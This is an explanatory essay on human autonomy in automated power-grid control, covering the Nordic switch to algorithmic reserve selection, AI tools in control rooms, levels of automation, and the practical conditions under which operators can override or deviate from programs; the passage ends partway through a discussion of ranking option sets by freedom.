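# Human autonomy and meaningful choice in automated control systems such as power grids

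## How a power grid is run and what automation is said to take from its operators

Automated control systems measure the state of a machine or a network and act on it without waiting for a person. Power grids depend on many of them, including relays with a fixed setting, controllers that adjust the output of power plants, optimisation programs and, increasingly, programs that use artificial intelligence (AI). As these systems take over more of the work, control-room operators have fewer decisions to make. Niet, van Est and Veraart (2021), in *Governing AI in Electricity Systems*, listed a decline of human autonomy among the risks of AI in European grids. Whether that description is fair depends a good deal on what operators decided before these systems took over, and how much time they had to decide it.

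### Balance, congestion and reserves

A system operator is the company that runs a grid. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a Swedish thesis on control room work, distinguishes two kinds. Transmission system operators run the high-voltage lines of an area that is often a whole country, and distribution system operators run the medium- and low-voltage lines of a smaller area. A transmission system operator does not run the plants that produce power or the factories and homes that use it, so it keeps the grid stable by paying others to produce or consume more or less. Engineers call the instruction to do so dispatch. The control room operator is the person on shift who watches the grid and gives or approves these instructions.

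Grids store very little electricity, so production has to match consumption at every moment. The frequency of the alternating current shows whether it does. In Europe this is 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz, and it is the same across the whole interconnected area. The frequency falls when consumption exceeds production, because the generators slow down, and rises when there is too much production. According to the Nordic Operations Development Group's *Nordic Balancing Philosophy* (2025), the system operators of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark try to keep it between 49.90 and 50.10 hertz. European rules allow 15,000 minutes a year outside that band, but the operators have set themselves a limit of 10,000.

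Each line in a grid can carry only so much power, so a line can be overloaded, or congested, even when supply and demand are balanced. System operators also leave enough spare capacity that if one line or plant fails, the rest can take the flow it carried. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written entirely by staff of the French transmission system operator RTE, describes the remedies. Control room operators can reroute power by changing how lines connect, alter the output of some plants, trim consumption by a few percent or use batteries. Switching a line is quick, but starting a plant can take hours.

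Reserves are production or consumption that stands ready to change on request. The Nordic companies hold enough disturbance reserves to keep the frequency from settling below 49.5 hertz after the loss of their largest plant or link, and they aim to return it to the normal band within 15 minutes. They do not size their restoration reserves for several disturbances in the same 15 minutes, so such a case would call for extraordinary measures.

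### From milliseconds to days

| Time available | Typical action | Who or what takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Cut off a faulty line; disconnect customers when frequency collapses | Relays with fixed settings |
| Seconds | Stop a drift in frequency, then bring it back to 50 hertz | Controllers at the plants and a central controller |
| Minutes | Call up manual reserves; reroute flows | Control room operators; since March 2025 an algorithm selects most routine manual reserves in the Nordic countries |
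| Hours or days | Schedule maintenance, buy reserve capacity, forecast demand and wind | Planners and control room operators, with forecasting tools and auctions |

A relay measures one quantity, such as current or frequency, and opens a switch when the reading crosses a set limit. People are too slow to do this job because a short circuit does its damage in a fraction of a second.

Automatic load shedding is a last defence against a blackout. Engineers install frequency relays at substations, each wired to a switch that feeds a block of customers, and stagger the settings so that some blocks are disconnected first and others only if the frequency keeps falling. In a hypothetical example, a grid loses several plants and is still 1,500 megawatts short with every reserve in use. The frequency falls to the first setting, and relays disconnect customers using 1,000 megawatts. The shortfall is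 now 500 megawatts, so the frequency keeps falling, but more slowly. At the second setting, relays disconnect another 1,000 megawatts of demand. Production then exceeds consumption by 500 megawatts, and the frequency rises.

Nobody in the control room approves these automatic disconnections. People choose the settings and assign neighbourhoods to relays beforehand, and they make choices again when they reconnect customers. The Nordic companies call the mechanism low frequency demand disconnection and treat it as a backup for extreme events. When few heavy generators are spinning and frequency can fall fast, they buy an extra-fast reserve, ultimately to keep those relays from acting. They use "load shedding" only for manual disconnection, where staff choose the area, guided by a rule that the area with the largest gap between its imbalance and its available reserves goes first.

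Reserves that act within seconds are controlled either locally or centrally. In local control, a controller at the plant reads the frequency and adjusts output. In central control, a controller at Statnett, the Norwegian system operator, sends signals to its counterparts in the region to bring the frequency back to 50 hertz. The Nordic Operations Development Group's *Nordic Balancing Philosophy* (2024) dates central control to January 2013 and attributes its introduction to worsening frequency quality. Central control depends on data exchange between system operators, which can fail. On 29 March 2026 such a failure left Fingrid, the Finnish system operator, without a control signal for Nordic frequency restoration all day, according to Fingrid's *Exceptional Nordic activation in the aFRR energy market* (2026).

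Automation took over the tasks that must be done within milliseconds or seconds long ago, without AI. Disputes about what operators are losing mostly concern work that gives a person minutes or longer to act. At RTE in 2020, that work was still largely manual. Control room operators relied mainly on experience to decide which remedies to try in a simulation tool.

### The Nordic change from telephone to algorithm

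The Nordic market for manual reserves is the clearest recent case of a machine taking over a human task. Until early 2025, control room operators at Statnett and its Swedish counterpart, Svenska kraftnät, jointly decided which manual reserves to use for the shared Nordic grid. They worked from a list of bids ranked by price and activated the reserves mainly by telephone, as Svensson notes.

These operators had to use their judgement. On mornings when they knew that consumption would rise but not exactly when, they often kept the frequency above 50 hertz before the change of hour, as a margin against the dip they expected. This sometimes used up the automatic reserves and left the grid more exposed to high frequencies.

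Statnett's *Confirmation of mFRR EAM go live March 4th 2025* announced the switch from 60-minute manual balancing to 15-minute automated balancing (the abbreviation in the title stands for the market in manual reserves), and Fingrid's *Business Context* confirms that it happened on that date. The new process runs as follows:

1. Companies that offer reserves send their bids up to 45 minutes before each quarter hour.
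2. Each system operator forecasts the surplus or shortage in its zones and turns the forecast into a request.
3. A shared algorithm selects bids across the region. It seeks to meet all requests at the greatest economic benefit that the free capacity on the lines permits.
4. Each system operator's own systems activate the selected bids, and 15 minutes later the cycle repeats.

This is a calculation with a stated objective and stated constraints, and it need not involve machine learning. The companies called it a move "from an operator-centred model to an algorithm-centred model" in Nordic Balancing Model's *Shadow Operation of the new nordic mFRR energy activation market* (2024), a webinar on a trial that ran with no operator in the loop. In the trial, the share of time with no manual reserve active anywhere in the region fell from 13% to 0.1%. Norwegian plants had to change their output more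 than twice as often. The share of quarter hours in which reserves went up in one area while others went down elsewhere rose from 21% to 77%. These results come from a test system, and the presenters warned that errors affected some of them, so they are a poor guide to exact volumes since March 2025.

The presenters use an example to explain the last of those figures, which looks like waste. Area A is 51 megawatts short and area B has 50 too many. Control room operators used to work from the region's net need, so they would let B's surplus cover most of A's shortage and activate only the remaining 1 megawatt. The algorithm activates all 51 megawatts in A, where extra production costs €30 per megawatt-hour, and reduces production by 50 megawatts in B, where producers pay €70 per megawatt-hour to buy back power they had already sold. Both methods balance the grid, but over an hour the algorithm's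 leaves the system operators €2,000 better off. The old method kept activations few and the algorithm increases economic benefit, so someone had to choose between those aims when designing it.

Control room operators no longer do the routine selection of bids, which they used to do every hour, but they still have a role in the process. They can suspend bids from the automatic selection for a given quarter hour or for a limited period. When a plant fails between two runs of the algorithm, they activate reserves directly, using their own judgement of real-time information. They still agree some exchanges with neighbouring companies by telephone, and they may call the providers if too few bids remain in the list.

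Svenska kraftnät's *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR)* cites several risks to system security from the new procedures and tools that came with the switch, and the Nordic companies bought additional automatic reserves to cover the start.

### How far AI has come by 2026

AI enters grid operation in three main ways: tools that forecast, tools that recommend an action, and programs that control equipment directly.

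Forecasting is the most settled use of AI in running the grid. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators in the United States and elsewhere have started to use AI to predict swings in supply and demand, monitor lines and isolate faults. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use it to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs. Outputs that are uneven or that nobody can audit hinder wider use. One expert quoted in the article said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why.

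Recommendation tools are newer. In 2020, Marot and colleagues argued for an assistant that proposes remedies and leaves the decision to the operator, because control room operators were watching dozens of screens that gave them plenty of information but few hints about what to do. They rejected a fully autonomous grid, arguing that only humans can reasonably provide the coordination, responsibility, accountability and explanation it requires. A few such tools have since reached control rooms, including the system operator TenneT's GridOptions, which recommends actions but does not carry them out.

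Much of the American work is still in development. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, describes federal funding for tools that would support operators in real time. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* covers a national laboratory that is testing AI tools in its own operations centre with Amazon's cloud company. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presents a dashboard that applies an AI model to control room alarms.

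Direct control by AI is still rare in control rooms, according to published reports. Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that adoption is accelerating in forecasting and planning but limited in real-time autonomous control, though this is a consultancy's summary and therefore weak evidence. An International Energy Agency survey of energy companies, described in Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, similarly found that deployment across the industry was slow and fragmented, held back by a lack of digital skills, scattered data and worries about cybersecurity. Because none of these sources counts control rooms, they cannot provide percentages, but they support a rough ordering in which forecasting is well ahead, recommendation is starting and autonomous action is exceptional.

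Automatic control has gone further outside the control room. Digital platforms switch thousands of flexible assets, which are batteries, electric cars, heat pumps and similar equipment whose charging or use can shift in time to help the grid. In *Exploration of digital platforms and artificial intelligence in the Dutch electricity system*, Kok, Wilbrink and colleagues (2022) found that these platforms were active mainly in the markets for reserves and that electric car charging was the busiest field.

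They also found that a platform selling reserves to balance the national grid can overload local lines. The distribution system operator, the company that runs the local grid, may not see this happen because large parts of its grid have no real-time metering. Dutch law at the time gave the operator only limited means to solve the congestion by controlling the equipment directly.

### The claim about human autonomy

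Niet and colleagues also had flexible assets in mind. Their paper surveys what AI could do for system operators and the risks that come with it. Its few sentences on autonomy contain three assertions that are easy to conflate.

The first complaint is that a system operator has "limited or no options" in managing flexible assets if AI manages them automatically instead of supporting the operator. This leaves room for AI that advises, which may even add options. RAND's researchers ran thousands of simulations of a working grid, in which operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions than before. Operators without AI struggled to make sense of their neighbours' actions, and the performance of the whole grid began to slip as more operators had AI. Simulations are limited evidence, but these suggest that one company's gain in options can make another's position harder to manage.

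The second claim is that automation makes it harder for a system operator to depart from the preprogrammed path, the course a program follows by itself under rules, objectives or training fixed beforehand. Niet and colleagues say someone might need to depart from it because the program is biased or because an attacker has got into it.

Third, the system operator may be unable to change the program because it neither owns nor developed it. System operators often buy AI from technology companies and start-ups, and few operators are experts in how the product works. Public companies that share a program also have to ask before they can change it. The Nordic companies, for example, plan to move their manual reserves to a European platform, with a target of early 2027. Fingrid's *Update to the timeline for the Nordic accession to the MARI platform* explains that the European project must first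 assess the changes that the Nordic companies have asked for.

All three assertions appear under the heading of human autonomy, but they are about system operators, which are companies. Employees can lose a choice that their company keeps, as when Statnett's staff stopped selecting routine reserves by hand while Statnett went on setting the terms of the selection jointly with its partners, and a company can lose a choice that no employee ever had. The paper does not separate these cases or examine what control room operators want. Svensson did ask control room operators, and those at transmission system operators expressed a need for more automation because the grid has become so complex. They were uncertain whether new tools would work well, and her results point to more passive work and to trouble when systems fail.

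Niet and her co-authors base this passage on existing literature and report no interviews, control room logs or trials of their own. One of the works they cite for the preprogrammed path is *Automation and Utopia*, a book by the philosopher John Danaher about human flourishing in a world without work, not about grid operation. They also cite small experiments in micro-grids (local networks that can run on their own) where programs had taken over a system operator's tasks. They say only that AI "might" limit human autonomy. In *Societal impacts of AI integration in the EU electricity market*, a 2023 follow-up on the Dutch electricity market, Niet, Van den Berghe and van Est again concluded that the digital infrastructure behind AI poses a challenge to controlling the technology, but they discussed the autonomy of market actors, a wider group than system operators.

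In the 2021 paper, Niet and her co-authors also assessed the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act. They judged that it dealt with autonomy only in part, because it required that people be able to intervene but set no limit on automation itself, and they asked for guidelines that would limit automation. Their judgment applies to the proposal, which the EU's legislators amended before adopting it.

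## What it means for a system to follow a preprogrammed path

Niet and colleagues apply the phrase "preprogrammed path" to AI in general without defining it, though AI includes many kinds of system. A frequency relay and a program trained on simulated grids both act without human approval, but an engineer can state in advance only what the relay will do.

### Four kinds of path

The simplest preprogrammed path is a fixed rule, such as "if the frequency is below 49 hertz, disconnect this block of customers". Anyone who has the engineers' settings for the relay that applies this rule can predict what it will do at any frequency, but not when it will disconnect customers or how much demand that will remove. The amount varies with how much power customers are using, so disconnecting a line that feeds offices removes less demand on a Sunday.

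A feedback controller measures the gap between a reading and a target, acts to shrink the gap, and measures again. In its basic form, a controller at a power plant follows this formula:

extra output = K × (50 − frequency)

Engineers set K, the amount of power a plant adds for each hertz the frequency falls below its target. If K is 500 megawatts per hertz and the frequency drops from 50 hertz to 49.9, the plant adds 50 megawatts. This stops the fall but cannot bring the frequency back to 50, because the extra output would vanish at that point. A second controller therefore adds up the gap over time and keeps raising output until the gap is gone. Engineers also set the target and the limits on output. They can predict how the controller will respond to a given dip, but not what the plant will produce over the next hour, because that depends on every disturbance during that hour.

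An optimiser starts from an objective and a set of constraints, and works out a new plan each time its inputs change. For reserves, the calculation looks roughly like this:

minimise (price of bid 1 × amount used) + (price of bid 2 × amount used) + …

The amounts must add up to the need, no amount may exceed the size of its bid, and no line may carry more than its limit. Suppose the need is 100 megawatts and two companies each offer that much, one at €50 per megawatt-hour and the other at €52. The program takes the whole amount from the first company. If that company raises its price to €53, the program takes the whole amount from the second instead. The Nordic reserve market's designers fixed the objective and the constraints, while bidders and forecasters supply the numbers. Someone with the same program and inputs can reproduce the plan, but until the inputs arrive, the designers can state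 only the criterion for choosing it.

A learned policy is a mapping, acquired in training, from what a program observes to what it does. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) describe one for overloaded lines in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*. Their company, enliteAI, won RTE's 2022 competition for programs that run a simulated grid, which had 118 substations and 186 lines. Every five minutes the program could change how lines connect, alter the output of plants or use storage. It learned by trial and error which connections to change, using a reward for keeping overloads low and a search method adapted from AlphaZero, a program known for playing chess and Go.

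RTE built the simulator and supplied the scenarios, and enliteAI chose the reward and the training method. Nobody wrote down what the program should do about any particular overload, but the developers combined the learned policy with ordinary rules and an optimiser. One rule keeps the policy off unless a line is overloaded, and another restores the default connections once the grid is safe. The optimiser calculates changes in plant output. The program then simulates the policy's remedy and the optimiser's, and picks the one that lowers the highest line load further. In the competition's simulated grid, this combination kept the grid running in 82% of cases, compared with 75% for changes in plant output alone, and cut the cost of those changes by 60%.

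Engineers can run a copy of a trained policy on any situation they can describe, but there are far too many situations to test them all. Fuxjäger and colleagues had their program plan a day's switching from a forecast, then raised or lowered the wind by 10%, or raised it by 25% in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25% in the other. Over three quarters of the switching actions still reduced congestion. A small share did much worse than doing nothing, with overloads that the developers called potentially disastrous. They had left changes in plant output out of this test, so the full program might have coped better, and a 2023 simulation is weak evidence of how a current product would perform in a real control room. The developers still had to run the test to learn which of their program's actions were fragile.

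### Whether "preprogrammed" fits a learned policy

In the strict sense, "preprogrammed" means that someone wrote the response down in advance, which is true of a relay but not of a learned policy. In a looser sense, it means that the action follows from earlier human decisions and current data, without anyone choosing it at the time. The looser sense covers all four kinds of path, including a policy whose training ended before it was deployed.

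A policy that keeps learning in service is harder to describe as following a preprogrammed path. People set its reward and learning method, but after a year of updates, its behaviour depends partly on events that its designers never saw.

Niet and colleagues worry that human freedom could shrink to the "set pre-programmed path of an AI". The phrase suggests a rigid machine, which is a fair criticism of a relay. A learned policy can respond to situations that nobody listed, but the control room operator may not know what path it will take until it has taken it. Bias and cyberattacks, the paper's two reasons for overriding a program, are also harder to notice when nobody has a description of normal behaviour to compare with.

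### Levels and stages of automation

How a program arrives at an action is separate from how much say a person has in it. A relay could ask for permission, and a learned policy could act without any. The usual way to rank that say is the ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. The labels "chooser", "vetoer" and "bystander" in the table are additions to the scale that mark the two points where the human role changes most.

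| Level | What the computer does | The human is a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Chooser |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Chooser |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Chooser |
| 4 | Suggests one | Chooser |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Chooser, of yes or no |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Vetoer |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Bystander |
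| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Bystander |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the computer so decides | Bystander |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | Bystander |

If a control room operator is busy with another alarm and does not respond, at level 5 the grid stays as it was, but at level 6 the action goes ahead. From level 7 on, the operator can no longer prevent the action, and the levels differ only in how much the program reports to the operator. The operator's choice narrows well before level 5, since at level 3 the program has already removed most of the alternatives.

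Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added a second distinction by dividing the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A relay performs all four. A tool that forecasts demand covers the first two, and TenneT's GridOptions also covers part of the third but leaves the fourth to people. In the Nordic reserve market, a shared algorithm makes the routine selection and each company's own systems carry it out. A single number for "the level of automation in the control room" would not show these differences.

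The risks also depend on which stage is automated. *Automation in Human-Machine Networks* (2017), citing earlier research on levels of automation, reports that machines limited to gathering and analysing information typically improve routine performance without making people worse at handling failures. Automation in general, though, can leave people less aware of the situation and less able to cope when the system fails. If that holds for grids, a forecasting tool is much less concerning than a program that also selects actions and carries them out.

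*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) defines each level of automation by the set of actions the machine controls, rather than by a position on a general scale. (HCPS stands for human cyber-physical systems, in which people and computers jointly run physical equipment.) In a grid, one design might let a program switch lines but not control power plants, and another might let it do both. A list of actions is less convenient than a number from 1 to 10, but control room operators can use it to see exactly which actions to expect from the machine.

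### Objections to the scales

The best-known objection to the ten levels is that they treat any control the machine gains as control the human loses. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) instead proposed separate axes for automation and human control. A surgical robot is highly automated, yet it gives the surgeon finer control over an incision. A camera does much of its work automatically, but the photographer still decides on the picture. Shneiderman argued that designers of systems for complex and poorly understood tasks should usually aim for high levels of both.

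He makes an exception for devices such as airbags and pacemakers, which have to act before anyone could intervene. He accepts low human control in these cases but asks for very careful design and testing in return. Automatic load shedding belongs in the same category. He also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that relied on a single sensor. The manual did not describe the system, and pilots had no training in how to override it. Too much human control can also kill, which is why some railways install equipment that stops drivers from taking curves too fast. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the argument and treats excessive automation and excessive human control as two distinct sources of failure.

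Shneiderman is right that automation need not reduce human control over a whole job, but in a single action, control given to the program is usually taken from the operator. If a program switches a line without asking, the control room operator did not choose that switching, however good the rest of the design is. Over a shift, the same program could increase the operator's influence on the grid by freeing time for harder problems or making more remedies usable. Shneiderman supports his case with examples of good and bad design, not measurements of how much control people had.

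Shneiderman is less fair to the four stages, which he reads as still implying that full automation is the goal. In their summary, Parasuraman and colleagues describe a way to decide which functions to automate "and to what extent", and they warn that automation changes human activity and can impose new demands for coordination. Shneiderman notes that Sheridan himself was surprised in 2000 that people had taken the published levels so seriously.

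Dekker and Woods (2002) make a deeper criticism in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that lists dividing tasks between people and machines cannot work, because automation transforms the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher, agree that models of levels and stages of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want researchers to leave artificial test situations and study the problems that designers of real workplaces face.

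When Marot and colleagues planned their assistant for RTE, they considered the five grades of automation that public transport uses for trains, from manual operation without automatic protection to unattended operation. The assistant came closest to the middle grade, semi-automatic operation, but they did not want to define it that way because the grades leave out how a tool and its user exchange information and how people in a control room work with each other.

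So the levels are a poor forecast of how well people will perform and a poor measure of how much influence a job carries. They remain useful for stating what a person can still do about one particular action.

### One overloaded line, handled four ways

Suppose that a line with a limit of 1,000 megawatts is carrying 1,100, or 110% of its limit. Relays will disconnect it after 15 minutes, and its power will then crowd onto other lines, which may overload in turn. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The control room operator has three remedies:

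- Change the connections at a substation. This takes a minute, costs almost nothing and brings the line down to 940 megawatts, but it pushes a neighbouring line from 75% to 95% of its limit.
- Raise output at plants on one side of the line and lower it by the same 300 megawatts on the other. Power spreads over parallel lines, so only 40% of the change, or 120 megawatts, comes off this one. At a price difference of €60 per megawatt-hour, an hour of this costs €18,000.
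- Discharge a battery, which takes 20 megawatts off the line and is not enough alone.

A program that minimises cost will pick the substation, but it has no record that a technician telephoned that morning to say a switch there had been slow to respond.

| Arrangement | If the control room operator does nothing | What the control room operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual choice (level 1) | Relays disconnect the line after 15 minutes | Use any remedy or combination, test it in a simulation first, or wait to see whether the flow falls |
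| One recommendation (level 5) | Relays disconnect the line after 15 minutes | Approve the switching, or reject it and look for another remedy |
| Action after a two-minute veto period (level 6) | The program changes the connections | Let it proceed, or stop it and find another remedy in the 13 minutes or more that remain |
| Action reported afterwards (level 7) | The connections have already changed | Reverse the change, add a change in plant output to relieve the neighbouring line, or suspend the program before it acts again |

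If the control room operator chooses the switching manually, they avoid the suspect switch. If the system recommends an action, the operator has to remember the call about the switch and reject the recommendation. If the screen offers only yes and no, an operator who wants the switching plus a small change at the plants must also reject the recommendation and build the combination by hand. If the system acts unless vetoed, the operator has two minutes to remember the call and object, and whether that is long enough depends on workload and skill. If the system reports only after acting, the faulty switch has already moved or stuck halfway.

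Being able to reverse an action gives people less control than being able to prevent it. If the control room operator restores the old connections, the line goes back to 110% and less time remains. Action at level 7 takes away more human control when a program disconnects customers than when it changes connections, because people can restore the old connections but cannot undo an hour without electricity.

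Manual control also relies on machines. Sensors and software produced the 110% figure, and if a sensor is wrong and the true load is 98%, the control room operator will choose freely among remedies for a problem that does not exist.

A small change to the design would support Shneiderman's case. If the control room operator could mark a substation as unavailable for the day, and the program had to respect the mark, the program could act at level 7 with no veto period and the telephone call would still affect the outcome. The Nordic companies can similarly suspend bids from automatic selection. This gives the operator real control, but they have to use it before the line overloads.

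### Choices that move to an earlier stage

Automation removes some of the choices operators would make during a shift and moves others to an earlier date. In the example, people who did not have to be in the control room when the line overloaded made several choices in advance. Someone entered 1,000 megawatts as the line's limit. Someone else decided that the program would give switching almost no penalty, although switching loads the neighbouring line and wears out equipment. Others listed the actions the program may take and set the veto period at two minutes, though they could have chosen five.

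Fuxjäger and colleagues show how much one such setting can affect what a program does. They gave their program a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it should prefer switching connections to changing plant output. At 0 it only changes output, and at 1 it only switches connections. They ran it on about 245 simulated days with congestion. At 0.5, the program needed roughly a fifth of the output changes it made at 0 and a little over half the switching it did at 1. At 1, it left 5.2% of the congestion unresolved, compared with less than 1% at every other setting they reported. On one difficult summer day, the program resolved the congestion at 0, 0.5 and 1, but with completely different actions at each setting.

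Whoever sets that number therefore decides, until it is changed, a trade-off between money and wear that control room operators would otherwise weigh case by case. The developers meant grid operators to set it and suggested that the best value may change with the day and the type of congestion. A company could let the person on shift adjust it, or leave it to a planning department or a supplier. The program and its level of automation are the same in each case, but different people make the choice.

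Researchers noticed the effect on jobs long before grid companies considered AI. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society lists planning the automatic operation, programming the computer and monitoring as parts of human supervision. On a large grid, engineers and market designers usually do the planning and programming, while the control room operator does the monitoring. However, the people Svensson studied expected their own work to shift towards understanding algorithms and fixing bugs.

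Niet and colleagues ask that system operators be able to deviate from automated paths even in fully automated systems. A company can meet that demand without an override by changing an objective or a limit in advance. But a control room operator who disagrees with the program during a shift may have to ask another department for the same change and wait weeks for it.

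## Options, and the ability to deviate from the path

A deviation is a human act that makes the outcome differ from the preprogrammed path. Changing a program's objective weeks in advance and stopping the program in the middle of a shift are both deviations, but they demand very different things of the person. A company could truthfully claim that its staff can deviate even if they only have a stop button.

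### Six ways to deviate

In the example of the overloaded line, the program's remedy is to change the connections at a substation where a technician has reported a slow switch. A control room operator who disagrees might be able to:

- refuse the switching, in which case the line stays at 110% of its limit until someone finds another remedy;
- choose another plan from a list that the program offers, such as a change in plant output;
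- edit the plan, for instance by keeping the switching and adding a small change at the plants to protect the neighbouring line;
- pause the program, for ten minutes or for the day, without proposing anything in its place;
- take manual control of that part of the grid and work without the program;
- change the objective, for instance by raising the penalty on switching, so that the program arrives at a different remedy.

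Refusing and pausing require the least knowledge, because the operator can act on a suspicion alone, but neither reduces the load on the line. Manual control requires the most, because the operator has to find a remedy while monitoring everything the program was monitoring. Changing the program's objective has the widest effect, because it alters what the program does in every later case, including cases the person who made the change never considered.

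An operator's refusal can also change the program. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed control room operators possible grid configurations and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They then turned the answers into constraints for an optimiser. This spares operators from repeating the same objection every shift, but it also removes the option for colleagues who might have accepted it.

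### Four conditions for an effective option

An effective option is an action that a person has the permission, technical access, time and knowledge to take. If any of these is missing, the option is only nominal.

The orders a control room operator may give depend on the state of the grid. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed eight control room operators at the Dutch and German grid company TenneT over two half shifts. When the grid is in a state of alert, they can ask a power producer to reduce output, and if the producer refuses, they can offer to buy the reduction. In an emergency, they can order it without the producer's consent. So during an alert, an operator may know which plant should produce less and have time to contact it, but lack the authority to order the reduction.

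Technical access can fail when a supplier owns the program. Suppose a program is using a line's winter limit in July, when warm air cools the line less and the safe limit is lower. The control room operator knows the right figure, the contract allows the correction and the line will not be heavily loaded until tomorrow. But the limit is in a file that only the supplier can open, and the supplier's office is closed until Monday. Access can also fail for physical reasons. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024), which describes TenneT's planning tool, mentions that some switches in TenneT's grid have no remote control.

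Time is the condition that changes most between planning and real-time work. The developers of GridOptions considered an hour of calculation acceptable because control room operators use the results to plan the next day. If a line will trip in 15 minutes, the same calculation will finish too late, even if the operator is allowed to run it, has it on the screen and understands it. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (El Manyari, 2025) reports a faster method that produced day-ahead plans from TenneT's historical data in 4 to 7 minutes.

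Operators can lack the knowledge they need even when the tool works well. Viebahn and colleagues found that a new set of plans every day could overload control room operators, who need to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they use it. An operator in that position has the authority, the time and the working remote switches to carry out the plan, but cannot tell whether it is safe.

With more time, people can often make up for a missing condition. A senior colleague can give permission, a technician can drive to a substation and an operator can study a plan. The same person may therefore have many effective options the evening before an overload and very few during it. A rule that lets people override a program gives them permission, but not more time or a better understanding of the grid.

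### How many options fit into 15 minutes

Suppose that relays will disconnect the overloaded line after 15 minutes, as before, and that the company has declared an alert but not an emergency. The control room operator needs 1 minute to notice the alarm and 4 to diagnose it, which means checking that the sensor is right and finding out why the load has risen. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The time each remedy takes is then:

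total = notice + diagnose + simulate + instruct and wait for the effect

The recommended switching takes 1 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 8 minutes. Shifting output between plants takes 1 + 4 + 2 + 11 = 18 minutes because it requires telephone calls and the plants respond slowly. By then the line has been out of service for three minutes.

| Formal option | Minutes needed | Is it effective? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the connections at the recommended substation | 8 | Yes, if the suspect switch works |
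| Isolate part of the grid in a "pocket" | 10 | Yes, but this part of the grid loses some of its backup |
| Shift 300 megawatts of output between plants | 18 | No, there is too little time |
| Order a wind farm to cut output without its consent | 9 | No, the operator lacks permission outside an emergency |
| Change the connections at another substation | 8, if its switch had remote control | No, the operator lacks technical access, and a technician needs 40 minutes to get there |
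| Use a new configuration that a tool found overnight | 8 | No, nobody on shift knows how it affects voltage |

The battery is not in the table because it cannot relieve the line alone, although it meets all four conditions.

Two of the six options are left, and the operator may have time for only one. If they try the switching first and the switch sticks, 8 minutes will have passed. They then need 1 minute to see that it has failed, 3 to simulate the pocket and 2 to create it, which brings them to minute 14. If the diagnosis had taken 6 minutes instead of 4, the pocket would come a minute too late.

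Control room operators do use pockets. Koster watched a senior operator create one to relieve an overload that no forecast had shown. It worked but temporarily put the grid at greater risk, and the operator then had to search several separate systems for the cause of the overload.

An operator could save time by skipping the checks and calling the plants as soon as they noticed the alarm, and the change in output would then take effect at minute 12. But changing output is expensive, and the sensor might be wrong. The operators Koster observed cross-checked before deciding because they are responsible for the result. Diagnosis is part of making a competent choice, so a company cannot simply treat the minutes it takes as spare time.

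Automation can lengthen or shorten the list of effective options, depending on which step it takes over. If a tool diagnosed the overload and simulated the remedies in 1 minute instead of 6, the change in plant output would take 13 minutes and become an effective option. But if a program carries out the switching unless someone vetoes it within two minutes, an operator who takes a minute to notice the alarm has one minute left for a diagnosis that takes four. They can veto the switching in time only if they already have a reason to, such as the technician's call, or are willing to act on a suspicion. A pause button helps because the operator can use it without a diagnosis, although the line continues to heat up.

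A system operator could time its staff in drills and replace the invented figures with its own. It would then know which options in its procedures the staff can actually use.

### Does a longer list give more freedom?

It seems natural to measure the operator's freedom by counting the options that remain. Economists have studied what this implies. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus, meaning sets of options, by how much freedom they give. They started from three axioms that seem reasonable:

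- No choice: all menus with a single option give the same freedom.
- Some choice: a menu with two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, does not change which one gives more freedom.

They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three is a simple count. The proof needs one more assumption, that comparisons chain together: if one menu gives at least as much freedom as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, then the first gives at least as much as the third. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives a short version, and four options, a, b, c and d, are enough to show how it works:

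1. The menus {a} and {c} tie, because neither offers a choice. Add b to both, and {a, b} ties with {b, c}.
2. The menus {b} and {d} tie for the same reason. Add c to both, and {b, c} ties with {c, d}.
3. So {a, b} ties with {c, d}, although they have nothing in common. The same steps show that any two menus of equal size tie.
4. The menu {a, b} gives more freedom than {a}. Add c to both, and {a, b, c} gives more than {a, c}. Since all menus of two tie, any menu of three gives more freedom than any menu of two, and so on upwards.

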